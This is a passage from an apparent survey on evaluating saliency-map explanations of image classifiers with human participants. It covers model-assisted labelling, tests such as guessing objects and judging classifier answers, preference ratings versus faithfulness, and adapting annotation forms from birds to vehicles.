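Balayn and colleagues relied on people in 2021 because software could not pick out parts such as stripes. Software has since largely overcome this limitation. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) used Grounding DINO, a model that finds whatever a text prompt names, to draw boxes around parts such as wheels, headlights and ears in 3,858 photographs of cats, dogs and cars. They checked the boxes by hand and found no significant errors. Researchers can use such boxes with a heatmap to answer closed questions about which listed parts it highlights.

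Naming things without a list is a different task, and the best evidence on how people and models compare at it comes from ordinary image labelling. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with seven annotators they had trained. The annotation tool suggested boxes from a detector and 20 possible class names from a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. Annotators could accept, edit or ignore these suggestions. For a second round of checking, the team switched to suggestions from stronger multimodal models.

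The change followed a test on difficult images where GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with the trained annotators. When the annotators saw the model's answer, they adopted it or added it to their own about half the time, and otherwise kept their own labels. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a model alone now labels better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people with a model do better than either. They base this partly on their experience of the project rather than on a controlled comparison of all three, but the disagreements do show that the annotators and the model each made errors that the other avoided.

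The suggestions may also influence annotators, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge. The risk is greater with heatmaps, where an annotator may accept "cross" for a patch that also covers some sky. As with suggested part names, the tool should show suggestions only after annotators have entered their own label. Saving both answers would show how often annotators changed their label after seeing the suggestion.

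A model can also replace one of the workers. Suppose it detects highlighted stripes 60% of the time, as a person does, and its misses are independent of the person's. One person and the model would then catch 84%, the same as two people, with 14 hours of human work instead of 28. Running the same model three times would add much less, because it is likely to miss the same stripes each time.

### Replacing the annotators

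Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared people with a fully automatic procedure on a task close to labelling heatmaps. They studied units that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from vision models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses another network's internal features as a large set of units, ideally with one recognisable meaning each. The automatic procedure works as follows:

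1. It divides each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a vision-language model describes every square.
2. A language model reads the descriptions for five images, along with how strongly the unit responded to each square, and works out what the unit detects.
3. Using that explanation, the language model predicts the unit's response to every square of ten other images, five of which activate the unit strongly.
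4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

Sixteen people did the same task for two units, working from the images themselves. The automatic procedure scored 0.66 for a unit that responded to branches and 0.88 for one that responded to water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Most people named both concepts correctly, as the language model did, so the procedure's advantage came mainly from predicting the units' responses. For someone who only needs names for highlighted areas, the gap between people and the procedure is smaller.

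However, seven of the 16 people did better than the language model at recognising test images that contained nothing the unit responded to. The model recognised four of the six such images. These seven people had also written more specific explanations. Recognising absence matters in a heatmap study because falsely reporting a "stripe" on a van weakens the score just as missing one on an ambulance does.

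Two units are too few for a general conclusion, and these two were probably easy. Across the 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset that Chiaburu and colleagues tested, the automatic procedure's average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Scores for people and the language model were correlated across individual images, at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

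Models can also predict how people would rate a heatmap. Kazmierczak and colleagues collected 633,000 ratings from 24 annotators, who judged 21,100 explanations on six questions, with five annotators per explanation. They then trained a small network, on top of a vision-language model, to predict the most common rating. Their stated workload of 147 explanations per annotator is unreliable for planning a similar study, because the totals imply about 4,400.

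The model's predictions of whether an explanation matched how the annotator would explain the class had a weighted kappa of 0.47 with the most common rating, compared with 0.85 for individual annotators. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The annotators' figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote helped decide the most common rating, but the gap is still wide. For whether the explanation was easy to understand, the model scored only 0.24, compared with 0.73 for individual annotators.

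The larger problem is that the ratings measure plausibility, which better predictions would not change. The annotators' answers to the first question correlated at only 0.03 to 0.11 with four measures of faithfulness. When Kazmierczak and colleagues built heatmaps to maximise the predicted rating alone, the maps began to highlight invented areas and leave out real ones. A predicted rating also can't be used to fill in a concept table, because it doesn't include the names of what the heatmap covers.

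In 2026, it is reasonable to let a model label every heatmap and have people check a random sample. Labelling 60 of the 300 images with three workers each would take 8.4 hours instead of 42. If the model and the people agreed on whether the sky was highlighted in 54 of the 60, the true rate of agreement would probably be between 80% and 95%. The researcher should look separately at the images where people said the sky was highlighted, because a model that never labels the sky as highlighted could still agree with them on most images.

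The model should be given the heatmap but not the predicted class, for the same reason that SECA hides the class from people. It should also be tested on a classifier with a planted bias, to check that the model identifies the cue behind the bias when the heatmap highlights it.

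## Comparing saliency methods by what people can do with them

Labels show what a heatmap covers, but someone choosing between Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad also needs to know which one helps people more. Researchers can test this by giving people a task with right and wrong answers and comparing their scores across methods. The tasks differ mainly in what they hide from the participant, which can be most of the photograph, the class the heatmap explains, or the classifier's answer.

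### Guessing the object from the highlighted area

Peek-a-boom is an online game in which one player, Boom, uncovers small areas of a photograph and the other, Peek, tries to guess what the photograph shows. In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) replaced Boom with saliency methods. Crowd workers first saw only the 5% of pixels that a method ranked highest. They chose from the correct label, several wrong ones and "I don't know". If they were wrong or didn't know, the interface uncovered more of the photograph and they tried again.

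The study used 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals. The heatmaps explained ResNet-50, a convolutional network that was already several years old. About 3,200 workers took part, and each combination of photograph and method got ten judgements. Lu and colleagues scored each method by the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of the photograph uncovered:

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} (r_i - r_{i-1})\,\frac{a_i + a_{i-1}}{2}$$

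Here $r_i$ is the share of the photograph uncovered at step $i$ and $a_i$ is the workers' accuracy at that step. Suppose 50% of workers are right when 10% of the photograph is uncovered, 80% are right when half is uncovered, and all are right when the whole photograph is uncovered. The score is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.735. A method scores higher if people recognise the object with less of the photograph uncovered.

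Lu and colleagues also had a network classify photographs that showed only the highest-ranked pixels:

| Pixels uncovered by | Food, people | Food, network | Animals, people | Animals, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.619 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.311 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.265 | 0.592 | 0.294 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.316 | 0.608 | 0.354 |
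| Random choice | 0.334 | 0.136 | 0.354 | 0.137 |

The last row gives the best estimate of chance performance, because the paper doesn't report the number of wrong labels, and workers could also reach the answer by elimination.

People did best with Grad-CAM on both sets. Lu and colleagues think this is because its coarse grid (7 × 7 cells in this network) uncovers connected patches. A patch of fur is easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels. Part of Grad-CAM's lead may therefore come from the shape of the area it uncovers rather than a better choice of area. The random baseline can't distinguish between these two possibilities because its pixels are scattered too. A fairer baseline would uncover a connected patch in a random place, or use the Grad-CAM map of a different photograph.

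Partial photographs also affected people and the network differently. Their scores aren't directly comparable, because workers had a short list of labels and several attempts, but the gaps between methods are informative. On animals, switching from Grad-CAM to guided backpropagation lowered people's score by 0.056 and the network's by 0.308. Guided backpropagation keeps mainly edges, and people can recognise an animal from its outline, but the network apparently needed more. A highlighted area that lets people name an object may therefore not be enough for the classifier.

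Like Deep Reveal, this test works badly for a classifier that relies on the background, because people can't guess "ambulance" from a patch of sky. It is therefore safest with a classifier known to rely on the object itself. Lu and colleagues recognise that a network may identify an aeroplane by the sky behind it, but they regard human recognition as the standard for interpretability.

The test needs few workers. The ranking of the methods stayed the same on both sets with one judgement per combination instead of ten. At the 50 cents that Lu and colleagues paid for 20 judgements on Mechanical Turk, this would reduce the cost from about $1,560 to $156. With even fewer judgements, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient swapped places on the animals, where their scores differed by only 0.016.

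### One guess from a fixed area

In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) used a simpler version of the task. Their method divides a photograph into shapes, such as circles and long strips, and estimates how much each shape adds to the class score. For every photograph, they uncovered the most important shape. For each of three other methods, they uncovered the highest-ranked pixels up to the same area, so that no method could do better just by showing more.

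Each of the 43 participants saw 20 photographs, five for each method, with the heatmap beside the partly covered photograph. They chose from four classes and "Not sure", so guessing among the classes would give 25%. (The paper reports 976 trials, although 43 people with 20 photographs each would give 860.)

Participants chose correctly 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP. Two methods that divide the photograph into nested regions, ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP, scored 85.6% and 81.6%. There was a statistically significant difference somewhere among the four methods (p < 0.01), which Prabhakaran and colleagues present as evidence that MorphoSHAP improves accuracy. This doesn't show that MorphoSHAP is better than Grad-CAM, which scored higher, though with about 215 answers per method, the two-point gap between them could easily be chance.

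Scores this close to 100% leave little room for methods to differ. Harder alternatives, such as four breeds of dog, would separate them better. The size of the uncovered area also depended on MorphoSHAP's top shape. If that shape included most of a dog, every method showed a large area, and the photograph was probably easy to recognise with all of them. Fixing the area in advance, for example at 5% and 15%, would avoid favouring any one method.

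### Naming the heatmap's target

A method can do well in these guessing tests by highlighting the main object, regardless of which class it is supposed to explain. Asking people which class a heatmap explains reveals this problem. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, 200 participants saw heatmaps of photographs that contained at least two kinds of object. For example, if a photograph showed a dog and a horse, they chose whether the heatmap was for the dog, the horse or neither. "Neither" was correct for some heatmaps because they were for something absent from the photograph, such as a sheep. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

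The heatmaps explained vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches a piece of text. Asked about a sheep that isn't there, these heatmaps often highlight the dog. The paper traces this to how the models represent words. Each word becomes a vector of length 1, and related words have vectors that point in similar directions. Many saliency methods use the vector in a roughly linear way, so the heatmap for "sheep" splits into two parts:

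$$V_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta \; V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

$V_{\text{dog}}$ is the heatmap for "dog", $\theta$ is the angle between the two word vectors, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ comes from whatever "sheep" doesn't share with "dog". The average cosine between the word vectors of two ImageNet class names was 0.59. With a cosine of 0.6, the heatmap for the absent sheep contains 60% of the heatmap for the dog. The proposed correction removes the shared directions from the word's vector before the saliency method uses it.

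The study compared five saliency methods with and without this correction, and four people judged each of the 1,500 heatmaps. The correction raised participants' accuracy, their confidence and their ratings of how well the heatmap worked. The published test statistics imply that the choice of saliency method accounted for about 15% of the variation in accuracy (leaving aside the effect of the correction) but only 4% of the variation in confidence, so measuring confidence alone would have missed most of the difference between methods.

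The ratings followed accuracy more closely, and the choice of method accounted for about 13% of their variation. Participants gave their ratings after learning the right answer, so they could see whether the heatmap matched it. This makes the ratings more informative than a first impression, but less independent of the accuracy score.

Good results here show that the heatmap changes when the target changes, but not that the model relied on the highlighted area, because software that outlined whatever the prompt named would get a perfect score. Rescaling every heatmap to the same maximum would make people less likely to answer "neither", because faint traces of the dog would look bright.

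### Judging whether the classifier is right

People who use a classifier often want to know whether to believe its answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) introduced two tests of whether explanations help them decide. In the agreement task, participants see a photograph with the explanation for one answer and say how confident they are that the answer is right. In the distinction task, they see four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different class, and pick the one for the true class. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in the agreement task and 25% in the distinction task. Both tasks normally hide the class names so that participants can't rely on what they know about birds or cars.

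For some explanations, Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four classes the classifier had chosen. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, covering four kinds of explanation. Two of these produce heatmaps: Grad-CAM, which they applied to ordinary convolutional networks, and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches. The table shows the results for photographs of birds from CUB and of everyday objects from ImageNet:

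| What participants did | Grad-CAM, birds | BagNet, birds | Grad-CAM, objects | BagNet, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 72.4% | 75.6% | 70.8% | 66.0% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 67.2% | 57.6% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Picked the true class when the classifier was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Picked the true class when the classifier was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | 30.0% | 26.0% |
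| Identified the classifier's choice when it was right | 69.2% | 50.4% | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| Identified the classifier's choice when it was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | 35.6% | 34.0% |

The first two rows show that participants tended to accept whatever answer they saw. With Grad-CAM on birds, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. Reporting only the first row would make the heatmaps look helpful, but someone who accepted every answer would score 100% on it.

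Accuracy was much higher in the distinction task, where participants shown Grad-CAM explanations for birds found the true class 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it was wrong. Participants could often tell which class the classifier preferred, even when it was wrong, but this led them to the true class only when the classifier was right.

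If the classifier is right on 80% of photographs, people who picked the class from the Grad-CAM maps alone would be right 0.8 × 71.2% + 0.2 × 26.4% = 62% of the time. Someone who ignored the maps and accepted every answer from the classifier would be right 80% of the time. Heatmaps help with decisions only if people using them are right more often than someone who accepts every answer, so a study should always report that baseline.

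BagNet always chooses the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so participants only had to find the most strongly coloured of four heatmaps. Surprisingly, on birds they did this just 50.4% of the time when the classifier was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart. Printing the totals beside the heatmaps would have made the answer obvious, but the task would no longer have tested the heatmaps.

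These studies are fairly cheap. Testing Grad-CAM on the distinction task with 50 participants cost $70, at $12 an hour. Kim and colleagues say that designing the study and its interface is the harder part, and they released theirs for others to use.

### The 2026 pilot

Tomczyk and colleagues adapted both tasks to test their bird classifier, which processes each part in isolation. They compared it with Grad-CAM and two existing part-based classifiers, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer. In each task, each of the 33 participants did three trials per method, giving 99 answers per method.

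In the distinction task, participants picked the true class 43.4% of the time with the new classifier, 40.4% with Grad-CAM, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer. The new classifier's lead over Grad-CAM was three answers (p = 0.81). Only the difference from PDiscoFormer was significant (p = 0.02), and Tomczyk and colleagues didn't correct for six comparisons across the two tasks. A standard correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008. In the agreement task, Grad-CAM did best, with an average accuracy on right and wrong answers of 64.6%, compared with 53.4% for the new classifier.

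The pilot was too small to distinguish methods that performed similarly. If all the answers were independent, 99 answers per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 answers per method.

People's results also didn't closely match the faithfulness scores. When Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts to test faithfulness, the new classifier scored far better than PDiscoFormer (a rank correlation of 0.34) and ProtoViT (0.11). Yet people did nearly as well with ProtoViT as with the new classifier, and no better than chance with PDiscoFormer. The way the explanations were displayed may have mattered more. The new classifier's explanations gave percentages and showed matching parts in an example photograph. ProtoViT's also showed example photographs, while PDiscoFormer's used coloured regions and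 a heatmap.

Results for the same method also vary widely between studies. Grad-CAM's average accuracy in the agreement task on CUB birds was 52.6% in the HIVE study and 64.6% in the pilot. In the distinction task, when the classifier was right, it was 71.2% in the HIVE study and 49.0% in the pilot. The participants, instructions and mix of photographs differed, so comparing a new method with Grad-CAM requires testing both in the same study.

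### What people prefer

Ranking methods by preference can give very different results from ranking them by task performance. After each guess in the MorphoSHAP study, participants saw the whole photograph, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and chose the one or two they found clearest and most accurate. The paper reports that they chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials, ShapBPT in 24.6% and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. Grad-CAM had produced the most correct guesses but was chosen least often of these three.

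The two results may conflict less than they seem to. In the guessing task, the fixed area trimmed Grad-CAM's map to its brightest part. In the preference task, participants saw the whole blurry map and had instructions to avoid highlights so broad that they became uninformative. That criterion is reasonable, but it put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. A neutral question, such as "Which heatmap would you rather use?", would have been a fairer test of preference.

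*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey that helps explain what people prefer. Zofia Frąckowiak, a master's student, collected 148 responses about photographs of familiar animals, such as elephants and zebras. Respondents saw up to six explanations per photograph and could choose up to two as the best, or none. They also said which features they considered most important for recognising the animal.

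ProtoPNet received 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643, but these totals are comparable only if each method supplied the same number of explanations. The links between what people expected and what they chose are more informative. People who expected an elephant's trunk to matter tended to choose ACE's explanations, and those who expected stripes to matter for tigers and zebras tended to choose ProtoPNet's. People seem to prefer explanations that highlight what they would look for themselves, as one would expect of a measure of plausibility.

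Respondents who had used explanation methods before preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, while those who hadn't used them preferred ACE. Colleagues' opinions may therefore be a poor guide for a developer choosing a method for the public. In early trials, the methods' different graphical formats confused people, so Frąckowiak redrew all the explanations in one style. Without this step, respondents might have based their choices on colour schemes.

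### Whether preference tracks faithfulness

In the MorphoSHAP study, the order of preference matched the ranking on one common measure of faithfulness, the deletion test, in which lower scores are better. On ImageNet, MorphoSHAP averaged 0.126 across three networks, ShapBPT 0.175 and Grad-CAM 0.253. But with only three methods, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

The ratings in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* point the other way. All the heatmaps came from the plain gradient method, but the networks had been through different training. Some had ordinary training, some had adversarial training (practice on images altered to fool them), and some had adversarial training with an extra step that smoothed their feature maps. The 65 graduate students rated heatmaps of clothing images from FMNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10, without knowing which network had produced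 which map:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives enough information (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Inspires trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness on clothing (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness on small photographs (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Classifier's accuracy on clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
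| Classifier's accuracy on small photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Ratings rose by more than a point while faithfulness barely changed on the clothing images and improved slightly on the photographs. The students also trusted the less accurate networks more. They hadn't seen the accuracy figures, so this wasn't carelessness. Adversarial training produced cleaner heatmaps, and cleaner heatmaps made the classifiers seem more reliable. Anyone who used these trust ratings to choose a classifier would lose about ten percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. (Adversarial training has other benefits, since those networks resisted deliberate attacks much better.)

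The ratings that Kazmierczak and colleagues collected were also nearly unrelated to faithfulness, so asking people which explanations they prefer can't replace testing faithfulness, even though the two may sometimes agree.

People also value explanations that don't help them much. Participants in the HIVE studies said they would choose a classifier without explanations only if it were, on average, at least 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. Their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they learned how they had done. Researchers who ask people how well they understand a method should ask again after showing them their scores.

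### Do automatic scores predict the human results?

If automatic scores ranked saliency methods as people's performance does, researchers could save the cost of a study. Lu and colleagues compared their crowd results with four automatic tests. These either kept only the highest-ranked pixels or removed them, and did so with or without retraining the network on the altered photographs. Their overall scores for the four saliency methods and the random baseline give these rank correlations with the crowd:

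| Automatic test | Food | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top pixels | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Keep the top pixels and retrain | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Remove the top pixels and retrain | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Remove the top pixels | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The test that kept only the top pixels agreed best with the human results, which makes sense because the network does almost the same task as the worker. The test that removed those pixels without retraining agreed worst. On food images, it ranked Grad-CAM last, behind random pixels, although Grad-CAM clearly ranked first in the human test. Lu and colleagues think that deleting many scattered pixels acts like noise that disrupts the network's predictions. Methods with scattered maps would then score well even if they had not found the important areas.

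Even the high correlations are limited evidence. With only five items to rank, a correlation of 0.9 or more in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Agreement that random pixels rank last also raises the correlation, but it doesn't help anyone choose between real methods.

Automatic scores no longer agree with human results when people have to judge the classifier's answers. Kim and colleagues compared their Grad-CAM results with three scores for how well the heatmap located the object, including IoU and the pointing game. The scores had close to zero correlation with participants' confidence in the agreement task and no meaningful relationship with their choices in the distinction task. They note that Nguyen and colleagues (2021) also found automatic scores to be a poor guide to human performance. Colin and colleagues reached the same conclusion about faithfulness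 scores when people had to predict the classifier's answers.

These findings probably differ because the tasks differ. People guessing an object from a few pixels need to see the object, so a score that rewards showing it can predict how well they do. People trying to spot a wrong answer need to notice some difference between its heatmap and that of a right answer. Covering the object accurately doesn't provide that difference, because a classifier can base its answer on the bird and still name the wrong species.

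### Which test suits which claim

A researcher should choose the test after deciding what to claim about the saliency method:

| Claim | Suitable test | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| It shows people recognisable evidence of the object | Guess the object from the highlighted area | Connected patches of the same size in random places |
| Its heatmaps change with the class they explain | Name the target, including absent ones | Guessing, and a method that always highlights the main object |
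| It helps people notice the classifier's mistakes | Accept or reject answers, with right and wrong ones reported separately | The same task without heatmaps |
| It helps people choose the true class | Pick from several explanations | Accepting every answer from the classifier |
| It helps people predict the classifier | Predict answers for new photographs after studying examples | People who studied the same examples without heatmaps |
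| People like it | Preference or ratings | Other methods in the same visual style |
| It shows what the classifier used | Change or remove the highlighted parts | Equally large changes elsewhere in the photograph |

The last claim needs no participants, and success in the other tests can't establish it.

In tests with people, every saliency method should explain the same classifier on the same photographs. Otherwise a better score may come from a better classifier, as it could have in the 2026 pilot. A study of how well people notice mistakes also needs many photographs that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is 95% accurate, 100 randomly chosen photographs will include only about five mistakes. Half of the photographs should therefore be ones it misclassified, and participants should know that wrong answers are common. The researcher can then weight the results by the classifier's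 real accuracy to estimate how much the heatmaps would help in ordinary use.

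## Moving an interface to another dataset

A researcher who wants to study heatmaps of vehicles may find a form that someone has already tested on birds. Reusing it could cause three separate problems. People might not understand the questions or be able to fill in the fields. Their labels might be less accurate than they were on birds. The saliency methods might also rank differently. For example, Grad-CAM might beat SmoothGrad on birds but not on vehicles.

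Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Annotators can fill in every field and still name the wrong part. They can also label both datasets equally well while the ranking of the saliency methods changes, because the methods produce better or worse heatmaps on the new dataset.

Balayn and colleagues used SECA's form on pedestrians, fish and vehicles, with 300 images for each classifier, so the fields suit different subjects. But they wrote the labels themselves, and compared a crowd's labels with their own only on fish. Each task had at most three classes. The Toloka students later used a similar form for 11 kinds of bird, but had no other dataset for comparison.

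No published study seems to have given people the same labelling form on two datasets and compared how accurate their labels were. A few studies have tested whether saliency methods rank the same across datasets, and their results disagree.

### Converting a bird form for vehicles

Suppose the bird form combines SECA's boxes and typed answers with lists like those Zeng used. Zeng took the colours, bill shapes and patterns from a bird identification website, and chose a diagram with coloured areas and simple terms because beginners would find it easier to read. The conversion might look like this:

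| Field | Birds | Vehicles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph beside its heatmap | Shown | Shown | None |
| Box around the highlighted area | Drawn by the annotator | Drawn by the annotator | None |
| Name of the part, typed | "crown" | "ladder" | Allow phrases such as "number plate" |
| Reference picture | One bird from the side | A vehicle from the front, side and back | Replace |
| Suggested parts | Crown, throat, wing, tail | Wheel, window, ladder, lettering | Replace |
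| Colour | Yellow, olive, tan | White, silver, orange | New list, with room for two colours |
| Pattern | Plain, spotted, striped | Plain, chequered, striped | New list |
| Bill shape | Cone-shaped, hooked | No equivalent | Remove |
| Background option | "Something outside the bird" | "Something outside the vehicle" | Reword |
| Visible text | Rarely needed | "AMBULANCE" | Add |

SECA's statistics need no changes for another dataset if the annotations fit the same kind of concept table. For example, when a saliency map highlights a goldfinch's head, an annotator draws a box, types "crown" and ticks "black". The same table can hold "ladder" and "silver" for a fire engine whose roof is highlighted.

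The attribute fields matter less for vehicles than for birds. Every bird has a beak, so a useful label often needs an attribute, as in "yellow beak". Only some vehicles have a ladder, so "ladder" may be enough on its own. It therefore makes sense to require an attribute in the bird form, but it can be optional in the vehicle form.

SECA hides the classifier's answer, but an annotator can guess it from lettering in the image, such as "AMBULANCE" on a door. Bird images don't have this problem. A separate text field lets the researcher check whether annotators describe the other parts differently when such a word is visible.

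The part lists for the two datasets should be about equally detailed. If the bird list has 15 parts and the vehicle list has five, someone who guesses will be right 7% of the time on birds and 20% on vehicles. Accuracy would then differ even if people read the heatmaps equally well.

A part list needs fewer changes when the new subjects have the same body plan. *A segment-based framework for explainability* (2025) scored saliency maps against facial parts, such as the eyes, ears and mouth, for classifiers that recognise pain in cats and horses and emotions in dogs. Tech4Animals, a research group at the University of Haifa, reports that the eye area mattered most in all three cases. The list clearly transferred, but the result is ambiguous. The classifiers may all have relied on the eyes, or the saliency maps may highlight eyes simply because they are dark and have sharp edges.

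Changing the wording can make results impossible to compare. Lee and colleagues changed both the question and the display between birds and faces, so their shares of "yes" answers don't measure the same thing. Some subjects also need a definition first. Two careful workers are unlikely to disagree about whether something is a wheel, but without a definition they could disagree about whether a house number is private. In *Characterising AI Weakness in Detecting Personal Data from Images By Crowds*, crowd workers inspected saliency maps using an established definition of privacy, and applied their views consistently from one image to another.

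### Resetting the display

A saliency cut-off that works on one dataset may hide important areas on another. *Less is More* (2024) compared saliency maps with bird parts that a hired annotator had outlined, following a field guide. For each method and species, the researchers chose the cut-off between 0 and 250 that gave the highest IoU. For Grad-CAM, this was 100 for cedar waxwings, 150 for Bohemian waxwings and 200 for three kinds of sparrow. Since the best cut-off differed even between two kinds of waxwing, one chosen on birds is unlikely to suit vehicles.

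Tuning the cut-off to raise IoU could hide a bias, so it is safer to reuse a rule, such as showing the brightest 10% of pixels in the saliency map. The share of an object that this rule can highlight still depends on the object's size. If a bird fills 10% of its photograph and an ambulance fills 44%, the highlight could cover the whole bird but less than a quarter of the ambulance. Cropping the photographs so the objects fill similar areas would reduce this difference.

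Sound recordings require a bigger change to the interface. Classifiers often process a recording as a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and pitch along the other. *An Expert-in-the-Loop Toolbox for Explainable AI in Animal Communication* (2025) examined models that identify individual capuchin monkeys from their calls. Experts label pixels of the spectrogram in a web interface, with optional help from software that suggests regions. They can listen separately to the sound inside and outside the region they marked. The toolbox then scores saliency maps against the experts' labels, measuring whether the two rank the pixels similarly, cover the same area and spread importance in the same way.

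Playback is the most useful idea here for other interfaces, because it turns the pixels back into sound that the experts can recognise. The toolbox's scores measure only agreement with experts, but an interface could also play just the highlighted sound and ask what it is. If a model recognised one monkey by the hum of a particular recorder, a listener could then report hearing the hum.

*Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) objects to showing clinicians Grad-CAM maps of heart sounds, because clinicians have no training in spectrograms. It describes a simpler display that adds up the heatmap over all pitches to show only when the important sounds occurred. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) also used time intervals for its human labels. Annotators marked clearly audible faults, such as a broken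 board, in 46 recordings by listening and inspecting spectrograms. The researchers excluded recordings in which the fault was unclear, which makes the labels cleaner but removes the recordings on which a converted form is most likely to fail.

### What is known about label accuracy

Zeng's beginners named bird parts correctly more than 93% of the time, but no comparable figure exists for vehicles. Accuracy might be higher for vehicles, because more people know what a wheel is than where a bird's crown ends. But vehicle parts have regional names, such as "boot" and "trunk", which someone would have to merge.

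The expertise annotators need depends on the question as well as the subject. An annotator describing a highlighted patch on a dog only needs to know a word like "ear", but one deciding whether the classifier named the right breed needs to know the breeds. Lu and colleagues found that differences in ability between crowd workers did not significantly affect their results, but their workers only had to recognise food and animals.

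*Human Teachable Concept Highlighter for Post-Hoc Visual Explanations* (Mirhaji, 2026) presents a system that helps citizen scientists (volunteers who collect data for research) tell bees from wasps. An expert chose body hair as the feature for bees and a pinched waist as the feature for wasps. The expert then marked one area with the feature and one without it in each of 400 photographs. The system learned from these examples to highlight the feature in new photographs.

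On 120 test photographs, the best version's top region had an average IoU of 0.275 with the area an expert marked, compared with 0.155 for a saliency map of the classifier. This is unsurprising, since the system learned from expert examples of the same features. Its highlights show what an expert would look for, whether or not the classifier used it.

No citizen scientists took part in the study, so it gives no evidence of their labeling accuracy. Mirhaji also selected bee species with visible hair and wasp species with a pinched waist, so the form might not work for other bees, let alone other insects.

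IoU can also change between datasets just because the parts differ in size. The smallest rectangle that Mirhaji's best version could highlight was 56 × 56, or 3,136 pixels. If a wasp's waist covers 20 × 20 pixels, even a rectangle centred on it can't score above 400 / 3,136, or 0.13. A bee's hair may cover far more of the photograph and allow a much higher score.

### ImageNet against dog breeds

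Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, provide the cleanest comparison of saliency methods across datasets because they kept the classifier and the question the same. One set of photographs came from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the other from Stanford Dogs, which has 120 breeds. Participants saw a photograph with the classifier's answer and its confidence, and decided whether the answer was right. Each participant had one kind of help:

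- the confidence score alone;
- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the classifier's answer;
- a heatmap from salient-object detection, in which a separate network marks the most noticeable object and ignores the classifier;
- the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

Before each question, participants read a short definition of the class and saw three examples. They answered 40 questions, ten of which were attention checks. Even this interface needed an adjustment between datasets. Participants had to pass all ten checks on ImageNet but only eight on dogs, which left 161 and 159 people respectively. The classifier classified a third of the photographs correctly and another third incorrectly, and the researchers had altered the rest to fool it.

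| Help | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient-object detection | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The order of the three heatmaps reversed between ImageNet and the dog dataset. Extremal Perturbation ranked first on ImageNet but last on dogs, where it was significantly worse than both salient-object detection and no heatmap. However, none of the differences between heatmaps were significant on ImageNet, so their order there was uncertain.

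A better test is how much the gap changed between datasets. Extremal Perturbation led salient-object detection by 1.8 points on ImageNet and trailed it by 5.0 on dogs, a change of 6.8 points. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 3.2 for that change. This is only weak evidence of a real difference between the datasets, because the change is the largest of three possible ones.

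The mix of photographs can also reorder the methods within one dataset. On unaltered dog photographs, Nguyen and colleagues report these rates:

| Heatmap | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Accuracy if half the answers are right | Accuracy if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 79.0% | 32.5% | 55.8% | 69.7% |
| Salient-object detection | 71.2% | 46.2% | 58.7% | 66.2% |

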